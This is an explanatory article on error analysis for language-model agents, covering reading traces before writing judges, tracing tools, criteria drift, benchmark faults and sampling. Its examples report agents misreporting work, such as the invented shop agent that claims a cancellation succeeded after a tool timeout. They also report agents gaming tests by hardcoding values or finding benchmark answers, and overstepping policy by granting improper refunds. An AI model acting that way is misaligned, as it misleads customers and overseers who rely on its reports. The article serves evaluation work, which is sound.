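# Error analysis on agent traces: reading real session records before writing automated judges

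## What a trace contains and how error analysis proceeds

Error analysis is a method for finding out how an application built on a language model fails. Someone who knows the product reads records of real sessions, notes what went wrong in each, and groups the notes into named kinds of failure. The team decides what to fix and what to test automatically only after this is done. *AI Evals* gives the fullest practical account of the method. It is a collection of questions and answers by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who run a paid course on the subject and have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. They present it as their opinion about what works in most cases.

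### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model application is ordinary software that sends text to a model and uses the output, for example by showing it to a customer. In an agent, the model's output also determines what the software does next. The output may be a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular function with particular values, such as `cancel_order` with an order number.

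The model cannot run the function itself, so the harness runs it. The harness is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and determines when a session ends. In each round, it sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user or the harness reaches a limit on time or rounds.

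Some writers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as equivalent and adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A failure can start in either the harness or the model.

### A trace, step by step

A trace is the complete record of one session: user messages, model outputs, tool calls, their results and the final outcome. Each entry is called a step. The trace below is from an invented example in which an online shop's support agent handles 4,000 sessions a month.

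| Step | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions | The shop's rules: customers may cancel an order until it ships, and the agent must ask for confirmation first. No rule covers a tool that fails. |
| 2 | Customer's message | Asks to cancel the desk lamp ordered that morning. |
| 3 | Tool call | `find_order`, with the customer's account number. |
| 4 | Tool result | One open order, number 7316, a desk lamp, status "processing". |
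| 5 | Agent's message | Names the order and asks the customer to confirm. |
| 6 | Customer's message | Confirms. |
| 7 | Tool call | `cancel_order`, with order number 7316. |
| 8 | Tool result | Error: timeout after 30 seconds. |
| 9 | Agent's message | Tells the customer that the order is cancelled and a refund is on its way. |
| 10 | Outcome | The session ends. In the shop's database, order 7316 still has the status "processing". |

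The timeout in step 8 left open whether the order system had received the request, since the cancellation might have gone through and only the reply been lost. The agent therefore had no basis for its statement in step 9, and step 10 shows that the statement was false. The lamp will ship, and the customer will pay for it. Someone who read only the messages would miss this and think the service was good.

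Anthropic makes the same distinction between a transcript and an outcome. A flight-booking agent may end a session by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Tracing products, the software that stores and displays these records, use "trace" more narrowly. LangChain's *observability concepts* explains that a trace in LangSmith covers one turn, meaning a user's message and everything the agent does in response. The steps inside it are "runs" and the whole conversation is a "thread". Arize's *Signals, Spans, Traces, and Sessions* also uses "trace" for a single turn, with "span" for a step and "session" for the conversation. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* describes observations, traces and, if the developer chooses to group traces, sessions. Even the definition in *What is a trace?* (2025) is slightly inconsistent, because it covers one initial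 query through to the final response but also includes multiple user messages.

This matters when somebody exports data. The cancellation session has two customer messages, so any of the three products would normally store it as two traces. A reviewer who drew only the first would see a polite agent asking for confirmation. Error analysis requires the whole session, which can be reassembled only if the developers set an identifier that its turns share (`thread_id` in LangSmith, `session.id` in Arize).

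### What the harness must record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) sorts the contents of an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. Reconstructing the inputs exactly as the agent saw them can be harder than expected, because instructions may come from several places at once. The paper is about benchmark runs, but a shop can easily have the same problem if its rules are in one file, its tool descriptions are in another and the customer's account details are inserted during the session.

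The cancellation trace shows what each missing piece would cost:

- Without the full instructions, a reader could not tell whether the agent broke a rule about failed tools or whether the shop never wrote one.
- Without the tool's result and its error, step 9 looks correct.
- Without the state of the database at the end, nobody knows whether the timeout did any harm.

A trace should also record handoffs to people. *AI Evals* advises continuing the trace after a human takes over, until the customer's need is met or the session ends. Husain and Shankar want the log to include the decision to hand over and the reason for it, the context passed along, the waiting time, what the person did, and the outcome. In their experience, many failures happen at the handoff, when the agent hands over too early or too late, or the human receives a customer with no history attached. For longer workflows, they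 add human approvals and every database write. Where several agents share the work, the trace should record each message's source and its place in the sequence.

Tracing software may not record all this by default. Several tracing products build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Software that follows its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* should leave out instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and may be sensitive. The values passed to a tool and the result it returns are also opt-in, but the type of error must be recorded when an operation fails. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also leaves out tool descriptions by default.

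In the shop's case, those defaults would record that `cancel_order` ran and ended in a `timeout`, but would omit the customer's request and the agent's false confirmation, which is the actual failure. An engineer could count timeouts from such a log but could not do error analysis on it. The standard also lets teams record the content along with the steps or, for production systems with sensitive data, keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and record only a reference. These conventions were still under development in spring 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now points to a new repository, so a team should check the current defaults before relying on them.

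Records also go missing for more mundane reasons. Langfuse sends data in batches in the background, so a short-lived program that exits without flushing its queue loses any unsent data. LangSmith rejects further steps once a trace has 25,000, and its hosted version deletes traces after 180 days unless someone copies them into a dataset. Arize says that "orphan" spans, steps whose parent step does not exist in the project, usually indicate incomplete recording. It is worth checking that a handful of traces are complete before reading a hundred.

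### Automated tests and public benchmarks

Practitioners call an automated test of an AI system an "eval". Anthropic defines it as giving the system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. The word also covers public benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks such as graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) or complex command-line work (Terminal-Bench). A team might use benchmark scores to pick a model to start from.

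A test of an application checks one behaviour of one product, with that product's own instructions, tools and data. *AI Evals* uses the example of an agent that cancels orders for a shop. One test could check whether the agent selected the correct order, and another whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the user. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives little information about either behaviour, because the benchmark doesn't involve the shop's systems.

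A code check tests a trace with an ordinary program rule and no model. For a cancellation, Husain and Shankar would have code verify that the agent chose `cancel_order`, passed the right order number, received a successful response, and changed the order's status before reporting success. The invented trace passes the first two checks and fails the other two. They would also check authorisation, since a correctly formed tool call is still wrong if the customer never agreed to it. In this trace, the customer agreed in step 6.

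A judge is a language model prompted to say whether a trace shows a given failure. It suits questions that no simple rule can settle, such as whether the agent explained clearly why it could not cancel a parcel already on its way. According to Anthropic, code-based checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Anthropic says a model judge can handle free text, but it costs more, can give different verdicts on the same input, and needs calibration against human reviewers before anyone relies on it.

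It is not always obvious in advance whether a check can be written in code or needs a judge. A rule that flags a failed `cancel_order` followed by the word "cancelled" would catch step 9, but it would miss an agent that wrote "that's all taken care of". It would also wrongly flag an agent that wrote "I could not confirm that your order has been cancelled". A team might use code to pull out every session with a failed cancellation and a judge to decide whether the agent led the customer to believe the order was cancelled. The team would need to have read some of the sessions to know that this is the distinction to test for.

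### The order of work

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a process that begins with a varied sample of traces. A person who understands the users reads them and writes free-text notes on what went wrong, without fixing categories in advance, which is called open coding. At the start the reader usually notes only the first upstream failure, the earliest error in a trace from which the later ones follow. For the shop's trace the note might be "confirmed the cancellation after the tool timed out". The reader then groups the notes into named, defined categories, a step called axial coding. Each category is a failure mode, a recurring way in which the application fails, and the list of failure modes with their definitions is the failure taxonomy. The team counts how many traces show each failure mode and uses the counts to decide what to fix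 immediately and what to cover with a code check or a judge. It then samples and reads more traces until they stop adding failure modes or changing existing ones, which is called saturation. The definitions will change during this process because reviewers' standards change as they look at outputs (criteria drift). The team repeats the whole cycle when the product changes significantly.

### Where the method comes from

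Husain and Shankar say only that they adapted the note-writing from qualitative research, but the vocabulary comes from grounded theory, which the American sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Glaser and Strauss objected that sociologists spent most of their effort testing existing theories. They wanted researchers to build categories from interviews and field notes, comparing each new incident with earlier ones, until they reached what Glaser and Strauss called theoretical saturation, the point where more material added nothing to a category.

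"Axial coding" came later, from Strauss's own work and his 1990 textbook with Juliet Corbin. Strauss and Corbin used it to work out how categories relate to one another as conditions, actions and consequences. In error analysis it now means sorting notes into groups. The aim is also less ambitious, to list faults and count them rather than to develop a theory of some part of social life. The way of thinking has changed less than the meaning of the terms. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) is an account of Husain and Shankar's course by a participant who had written books and a doctorate and was struck by how closely the work resembled a historian's.

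The other source of the method is error analysis in machine learning. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Andrew Ng recommends examining about a hundred examples that a classifier got wrong and tallying the causes in a spreadsheet. If 5 of 100 mistakes in a cat detector are pictures of dogs, then handling dogs perfectly can remove at most about 5% of the errors, so the problem isn't worth a month's work. The counting step in trace reading serves the same purpose. But the engineer in Ng's example already knows which pictures the classifier got wrong, because each one has a correct label. Nobody has labelled the shop's 4,000 sessions, and the one with the desk lamp ends in a cheerful confirmation, so whoever reads the traces has to find the failures before sorting them.

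## Why read traces before writing judges

Judges written only from the shop's rules would miss the failure in the desk lamp session. The team could write them without reading any traces, because it already has written rules for its support agent and a language model can turn each rule into a judge's prompt within minutes. For this session, the team would get two questions from the rules: had the order already shipped, and did the agent ask for confirmation before cancelling? The order had not shipped and the agent did ask, so a judge built on those questions would pass the session even though the lamp would still arrive.

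One reason to read traces first is that agent failures are hard to predict. *AI Evals* contrasts language-model applications with traditional software, whose failures an engineer can largely predict. A cancellation form accepts little more than an order number, but a support agent has to handle whatever a customer types. The podcast How I AI gives an example from Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant answers people looking for apartments. One person opened with "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about special offers when it should have asked what the person meant, and the misunderstanding affected the rest of the conversation. Someone inventing test messages would probably have written "How much is the rent on a four-month lease?", which the assistant might have handled correctly.

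People also find out what they want from an application by watching it work. Husain and Shankar describe a support agent that always follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human. The team may realise how much this frustrates customers only after reading a few of the conversations.

A judge evaluates only what its prompt specifies. If its author wrote the prompt before reading any traces, the pass rate measures only how often the agent avoided the failures the author had imagined. A detailed rubric can narrow a human reviewer's attention in the same way, which is why Husain and Shankar advise against writing one before reading some examples.

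### Criteria drift

The main evidence that reviewers learn their standards by looking at outputs comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a small study that observed nine practitioners as they built automated checks for a language-model application. Shankar, the lead author, also co-wrote *AI Evals* and is one of the method's chief advocates.

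The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria based on the application's prompt, and the user can edit, delete or add to them. The tool generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as judge prompts. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the candidates that best match those marks.

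The researchers advertised on Twitter and recruited the first nine people who had built language-model software for a company or product. The application had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks while thinking aloud.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted their existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to work out whether the rule against hashtags covered that. This participant said, "I think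 it's hard to know until you see it."

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them define the criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift, and concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs.

The hashtag rule also caused trouble for the automated checks. Two participants got the same code check, which looked for the hash character. This worked for the participant who objected only to the symbol. The other did not want Nike extracted at all, and no amount of grading could fix a check based on a different reading of the rule.

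Some of the results support writing criteria before reading traces. Seven of the nine participants asked for suggested criteria before grading anything, and eight of the nine said the suggestions, which were drawn from the prompt alone, reflected what they wanted. Still, one of the seven said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, and one of the two who graded first found rules that were missing from the prompt.

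The study shows that drift happens, but it covered only nine people in sessions of about an hour, so it can't establish how often drift changes a decision that matters or whether it eventually stops. Shankar and colleagues expect drift to continue because the criteria were adapting to the model's behaviour, but they did not follow anyone beyond those sessions. The outputs were also short lists from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are much simpler than an agent's trace.

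In the proper-noun example, the two participants may have come to understand their requirement better, or they may have lowered it to match what the model could do. Someone reading the shop's traces could likewise start to accept slow handovers because every session has one.

Other reports of drift come from product work. Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, describes working with Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb on an assistant that writes database queries. Reading the outputs made Carter realise that he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently. In the ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts who saw a chatbot's outputs next to a judge's scores disagreed with some of the scores, which led to clearer wording, different scales and more guidance for the judge. *Scientific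 judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that if a team tunes a system to one round of human ratings, the apparent improvement might vanish once the raters' standards have changed.

### Faults in τ-Bench Airline

Reading traces can also show that an existing test is wrong. τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, has 50 customer-service tasks. In each one, the agent talks to a simulated customer, reads and edits a database, and must follow a policy document. The benchmark's usual score is pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts.

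Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these to write a rubric, had two language models apply it to the logs, and then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty:

- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
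- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, so the conversation could go somewhere the answer key did not allow for.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading was broken. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

Removing these faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. They were exactly half of the benchmark, so the two averages imply a score of only about 1.6% on them. Almost all the agent failures recorded on those tasks were uninformative.

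The result is fairly solid, because a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on the list of Kirgis and colleagues. But the rubric covered only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so it could not identify tasks on which agents received credit they did not deserve. The language models were also less reliable than the human check. The researchers considered 12 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged to be sound, and 9 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged.

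The logs also showed how often agents broke policy under pressure, which the score could not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to a company choosing between them.

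### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Several of the same researchers had worked on a larger project the year before. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search some of the logs for behaviours such as broken instructions, failed tool calls and shortcuts. For three of the benchmarks, the search covered 1,634 transcripts.

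They found agents that typed plausible values into their code to pass a test, and agents that came across the benchmark's answers online. On the airline tasks, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method although the customer's budget was $1,000. Another refunded $200 when the rules allowed only $100.

The airline benchmark's official code includes an agent that shows the model worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues learned from the logs that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard all the results. They write that they would never have found the leak from accuracy scores alone.

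Their counts also show why a fault in a trace is not necessarily the cause of a failure. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents violated an instruction in 67% of the failed tasks, but also in 45% of the successful ones. Obstacles such as a crashing browser were much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 56% of failures and 2% of successes. The researchers still could not tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or to another error. To find out, they would have had to restart each run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they did not have the resources to do.

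Hand checks of three of the searches confirmed between 87% and 100% of the flagged cases. The researchers did not measure how many cases the searches missed. Both projects used a rubric and a language model for much of the reading, so they support examining the records but only indirectly support open coding.

### Nurture Boss and generic metrics

Nurture Boss is closer to the shop's situation, because its team was reading conversations from a real product. According to Husain, the founder's team built a simple viewer with a space for notes beside each conversation. After annotating dozens of conversations, they saw that the assistant struggled with dates. It failed 66% of the time when people wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and worked on the assistant until its success rate on dates rose from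 33% to 95%. Awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and rescheduling problems together accounted for more than 60% of everything they noted.

This is a consultant's account of a successful project. Husain gives no sample sizes and does not say whether the 95% comes from new conversations or from the tests the team had been working against. No comparable team tried to improve the same assistant without reading traces. But the useful finding, about "dates relative to today", was so specific that a list of general quality measures would be unlikely to include it.

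Many evaluation products offer such a list, with ready-made scores for qualities like helpfulness, coherence or toxicity. Husain calls these metrics "worse than useless" as measures of quality. He has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a helpfulness score while users still struggled with basic tasks, and he thinks a dashboard full of scores spreads a team's attention too thinly. In the desk lamp session, the agent's last message is clear, polite and relevant, so a helpfulness judge given only the conversation would probably score it highly.

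*AI Evals* makes the same case against similarity metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. A property assistant can offer a viewing at an unavailable time in a sentence almost identical to the correct one. Husain and Shankar accept these metrics for search and retrieval, and generic scores for finding traces to read.

The objection to generic scores rests on experience with clients. Nobody in these accounts measured how closely the scores track users' problems across many products, and in some products the correlation may be decent. A team that wants to rely on one can check it against its own reading of a few dozen traces.

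### Writing tests first for known requirements

Some requirements do not depend on what anyone finds in the traces. The shop knows before launch that its agent must not cancel an order without the customer's agreement, so it has little reason to wait for real sessions before testing for that. Writing tests in advance also makes the team agree on what it wants, and it offers some protection against the bad kind of criteria drift, in which reviewers get used to whatever the model does.

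Rare and serious failures strengthen this case. A fault that affects one session in 1,000 would occur about four times a month at the shop. Someone who read 100 random sessions would have roughly a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If the fault is a refund to the wrong person's card, the team should anticipate it rather than wait for an example.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, recommends that evaluators start by defining exactly what a judge should measure and draw the criteria from earlier work by evaluation experts. It also recommends that anyone who proposes new criteria explain how they validated them. This advice makes sense for a researcher who wants to compare summaries across studies. It is less useful to a shop whose agent has its own tools and policies, although an existing list of criteria might help the team notice something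 it would otherwise overlook.

Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" to the question of whether to write evaluators before features. They think teams waste effort on imagined errors and get stuck deciding what to evaluate. But they make an exception for constraints where success is clear in advance, such as a rule never to mention competitors. Most of the shop's known rules need only a code check, which is quick to write and easy to discard. The remaining disagreement is about judges for vaguer qualities. Each of these judges needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so a wrong guess about what to measure wastes much more work.

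Reading alone does not produce a good judge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building automated scoring, accepts that people discover criteria by looking at outputs. But it says scoring also requires both rules that cover every case and a comparison of outputs across score levels to see which criteria separate high scores from low ones.

### Judging by outcomes alone

Another objection is that reading the steps is unnecessary because only the result matters. The shop wants the right orders cancelled and the right amounts refunded. An agent that achieves this by an unexpected route has succeeded, and a reviewer who insists on a particular route may penalise a good solution. Outcome checks are also practical to run on all 4,000 sessions.

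The desk lamp session partly supports this view, since a code check on the order's status would have caught the failure. Any team that can write such a check should have one.

An outcome check would give the team a list of uncancelled orders but no explanation. Some customers will have changed their minds, some will have asked too late, and in some cases the agent will have ignored a timeout. Only the last group requires a fix to the agent or its tools. Outcome checks can also be wrong. Half of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline had faults that people found only by comparing the logs with the answer key.

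Kirgis and colleagues add that an evaluation has to predict an agent's future behavior as well as record whether it succeeded once. An agent that guessed correctly between two similar orders has the same outcome as one that checked, but it will do worse on later tasks. Failures with the same score can also differ in severity. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

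### Starting with a question: the seven steps

Researchers who study AI systems usually open a log to answer a specific question. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. Its contributors come from several organisations that test AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR. In the guide, a "scanner" is any automated check of a log, whether by code or by a judge. The running example is an evaluation on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges.

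| Step in the guide | What the researchers did in the example | The corresponding work in error analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to check whether the evaluation's results were valid | Ask only what goes wrong for users |
| 2. Prepare a database of logs | Removed empty and incomplete runs and standardised the rest | Draw a varied sample and keep broken sessions, which may be failures |
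| 3. Explore the logs | Read some low-scoring transcripts and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway | Read each sampled trace and note whatever went wrong |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether refusals were causing the failures | Group all the notes into failure modes and count them |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Prompted a model to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal | Write a code check or judge for the failure modes that justify one |
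| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples, with 99.0% agreement | Compare the judge with human labels |
| 7. Use the results | Counted refusals for each model | Fix the application and read new traces |

In both procedures, people read traces before writing the judge. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are tempted to rush or skip reading the data manually. In their example, the researchers tried a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" before building the scanner. The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways.

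The procedures diverge at step 4. The researchers had noticed refusals, so they measured those precisely but didn't count anything else that lowered the scores. In error analysis, you count failures before choosing which ones to pursue. The guide also suggests reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts to get through more of them, which would be risky in error analysis because the first upstream failure is often in the middle.

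Starting with a stated question helps because it determines how much evidence is enough. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. A few confirmed cases are enough to show the danger, so the search should aim to miss as few as possible and can tolerate false alarms. Estimating how much a behaviour reduces an agent's success requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms. If the shop's finance department asks whether the agent gives refunds to people who are not entitled to them, the team should start with that question. But when the agent is new and nobody knows what is wrong with it, the team has no good question to start with.

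Criteria drift also appears in the guide's example, although the authors do not use the term. They had already stated a purpose, read transcripts and defined four categories when they checked the scanner's results and noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable. They expanded their definition of indirect refusal to include this and ran the scanner again.

### The cost, and the missing comparison

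Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that they spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects. The figure includes building and checking evaluators, though they say most of the effort should go into understanding failures. Evaluation is their business, so the figure is probably higher than an ordinary team would need.

Their minimum is far smaller, at 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. At that pace of 36 to 90 seconds per output, the shop's team would need 1 to 2.5 hours for 100 sessions and 40 to 100 hours for a month's 4,000. The estimate is only plausible for short sessions like the one with the desk lamp. Some of that time isn't extra, because the team needs labelled examples for a judge anyway and can reuse traces it has already read.

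The objection about cost is more serious for long traces. Having a strong model read million-token logs several times can be prohibitively expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection and reply that, in their judgement, reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs, but they do not measure this.

A controlled comparison would help show whether reading traces first leads to better judges, but none of the researchers and practitioners discussed here ran one. One group could read a sample of traces before writing its judges, while another wrote judges from the product's rules and used the saved hours to improve them. An independent reviewer would then count how many real failures each group's judges caught in fresh traces, and how many good traces they flagged by mistake. Dubois and colleagues say that much of what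 is known about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes, and they call for rigorous studies of which strategies work best.

The closest result is an offline test in which Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria chosen by people, with SPADE, which writes criteria and checks without human input. The test used two applications, one that extracted information from 84 transcripts of medical calls and one that wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products.

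| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

Having a person choose the criteria helped considerably with the product descriptions. In the medical calls it did not improve detection, but it got the same result with fewer checks. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, two of the researchers graded all the outputs, and the two systems selected their checks differently. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of reading the outputs from the effect of involving a person.

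The shop's team can run a rough version of the missing experiment on itself. Before anyone opens a trace, each member writes down the failures they expect and how common they think each is. After reading 100 traces, they compare those lists with their notes.

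## Choosing which traces to read

The shop's team has time to read 100 of a month's 4,000 sessions, or 2.5%, so how it picks them largely determines which failures it can find. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) list five methods, from the most exploratory to the most targeted: drawing traces at random, clustering similar ones, looking at extreme values, following a classifier's flags and following users' complaints. They advise a new team to start with the exploratory methods because it does not yet know what to look for.

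### Random samples

A random sample gives every session the same chance of selection, so it doesn't require guessing where the failures are, but it can miss rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the probability that none of n independent random traces will contain it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of sessions with the failure | Sessions a month at the shop | Chance in 20 traces | In 60 | In 100 | In 299 |
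|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 64% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 40 | 18% | 45% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 26% |

Sixty random traces are enough to be fairly sure of seeing any one failure that affects 5% of sessions. For a failure that affects 1%, you need 299 traces to be equally sure. But if the agent has ten independent failures that each affect 5% of sessions, 60 traces have only about a 62% chance of including all ten.

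The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a failure that never appears in the sample. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were tempted to report a complication's rate as zero because they had not yet seen one. If the shop's 60 random traces contain no wrong refund, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3/60, or 5%, which means up to 200 wrong refunds a month.

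The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out. But n is then the size of the subgroup. If only 10 of the 60 sessions involve a refund and all 10 go well, up to 26% of refund sessions could still go wrong. (That figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough below about 30.)

These numbers are reliable only if the reader checks each trace thoroughly, including the tool results. A larger sample doesn't make up for skipping them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find zero events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The traces also have to come from the whole month, because an outage of the order system could put a timeout in every session from one afternoon and in almost none from the other days.

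The shop should save the list of sessions it drew from as well as the 60 it drew. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which describes a method of annotating customer-service traces, picked its first 32 traces with a hash, a calculation that turns each trace's identifier into a random-looking number and gives the same number every time. Anyone with the list of traces can repeat such a draw. But the researchers' record of the first draw lists a pool of 416 traces, and they could not establish how this pool related to the 436 traces in a later split of the data.

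The list of traces to choose from should include sessions that crashed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) left out 1,197 of a possible 5,040 coding-agent runs because they had ended abnormally or never finished. This was reasonable in a study of how agents behave, but a customer whose session crashes halfway through a refund has experienced a failure, whatever caused it.

### Strata and clusters

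A random sample has the same mix as the traffic, so it can be repetitive. If most of the shop's customers want to know where their parcel is, most of the 60 traces will be about parcels.

Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the sessions into groups, or strata, and drawing some from each. The shop might group sessions by workflow (cancellations, returns, refunds, delivery questions) or by kind of customer. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends that the first 100 traces cover different users and workflows, and suggests having a coding agent help select them. However, strata only cover divisions someone has thought of. For example, a team that had stratified Nurture Boss's conversations by workflow would have had no particular reason to collect the ones with relative dates.

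Clustering groups similar traces without predefined categories. Software converts each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar traces close together, and groups the traces that are close. The team then reads a few from each group. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses embeddings of coding agents' runs in this way to choose a small set of test tasks that represents the range of behaviour.

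Embeddings can also help find unusual actions. *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for spotting misbehaviour, compares one group of agent actions with the others and ranks actions for a person to review. An action's score is a weight for how over-represented its region of the embedding space is in that group, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. Including distance keeps the list from filling with near-duplicates. In one test, the regions it highlighted included a cluster of actions that exploited a code repository's history.

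The result depends on which parts of a session the software compares. If it embeds only customers' messages, the desk lamp session looks like any other cancellation. An embedding that includes tool results might place it with other timeouts, though the timeout is only one step in ten and could easily have too little effect on the embedding. Reviewers can also have a model keep choosing traces as they label, as Shankar does in a walkthrough that Husain and Shankar describe.

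### Long sessions and other extremes

Most tracing software can sort sessions by number of steps, tool calls, retries or response time, so finding the ones with extreme values takes almost no setup. Husain and Shankar warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. A session in which a customer changes five orders will be very long, but it may go perfectly.

Length is the obvious first measure, and there is some evidence about it from coding agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) re-examined this with 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks.

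Failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, which produce more failures, so difficulty alone might explain the difference. The relationship reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks (63%).

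Session length can still help in choosing which traces to read, although Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that nobody should use it as a standalone signal of failure. The shop has one agent and requests of varying difficulty, as in their first comparison. Its longest sessions probably contain more failures than average because they contain more of the hard requests.

The reversed result has a confounder too. Holding the task fixed means comparing different agents, and the agents that succeeded more often also tended to spend more of their steps testing their work. Each agent tried each task only once, so the data can't show whether a given agent does worse on a given task when it takes longer.

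It is a mistake to treat long sessions as bad or to make shorter sessions a goal. If the agent had looked up order 7316 after the timeout, before telling the customer anything, the session would have been at least one step longer, but the customer would have got a true answer.

*OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for faults in how agents carry out tasks, computes risk scores from fixed rules about the steps in a run. It uses these scores to choose which runs get closer annotation, not as labels. It also sorts runs by both outcome and risk, which isolates the ones that succeeded despite a worrying process. At the shop, that group would include a refund that went through correctly on the fourth attempt.

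### Complaints and ratings

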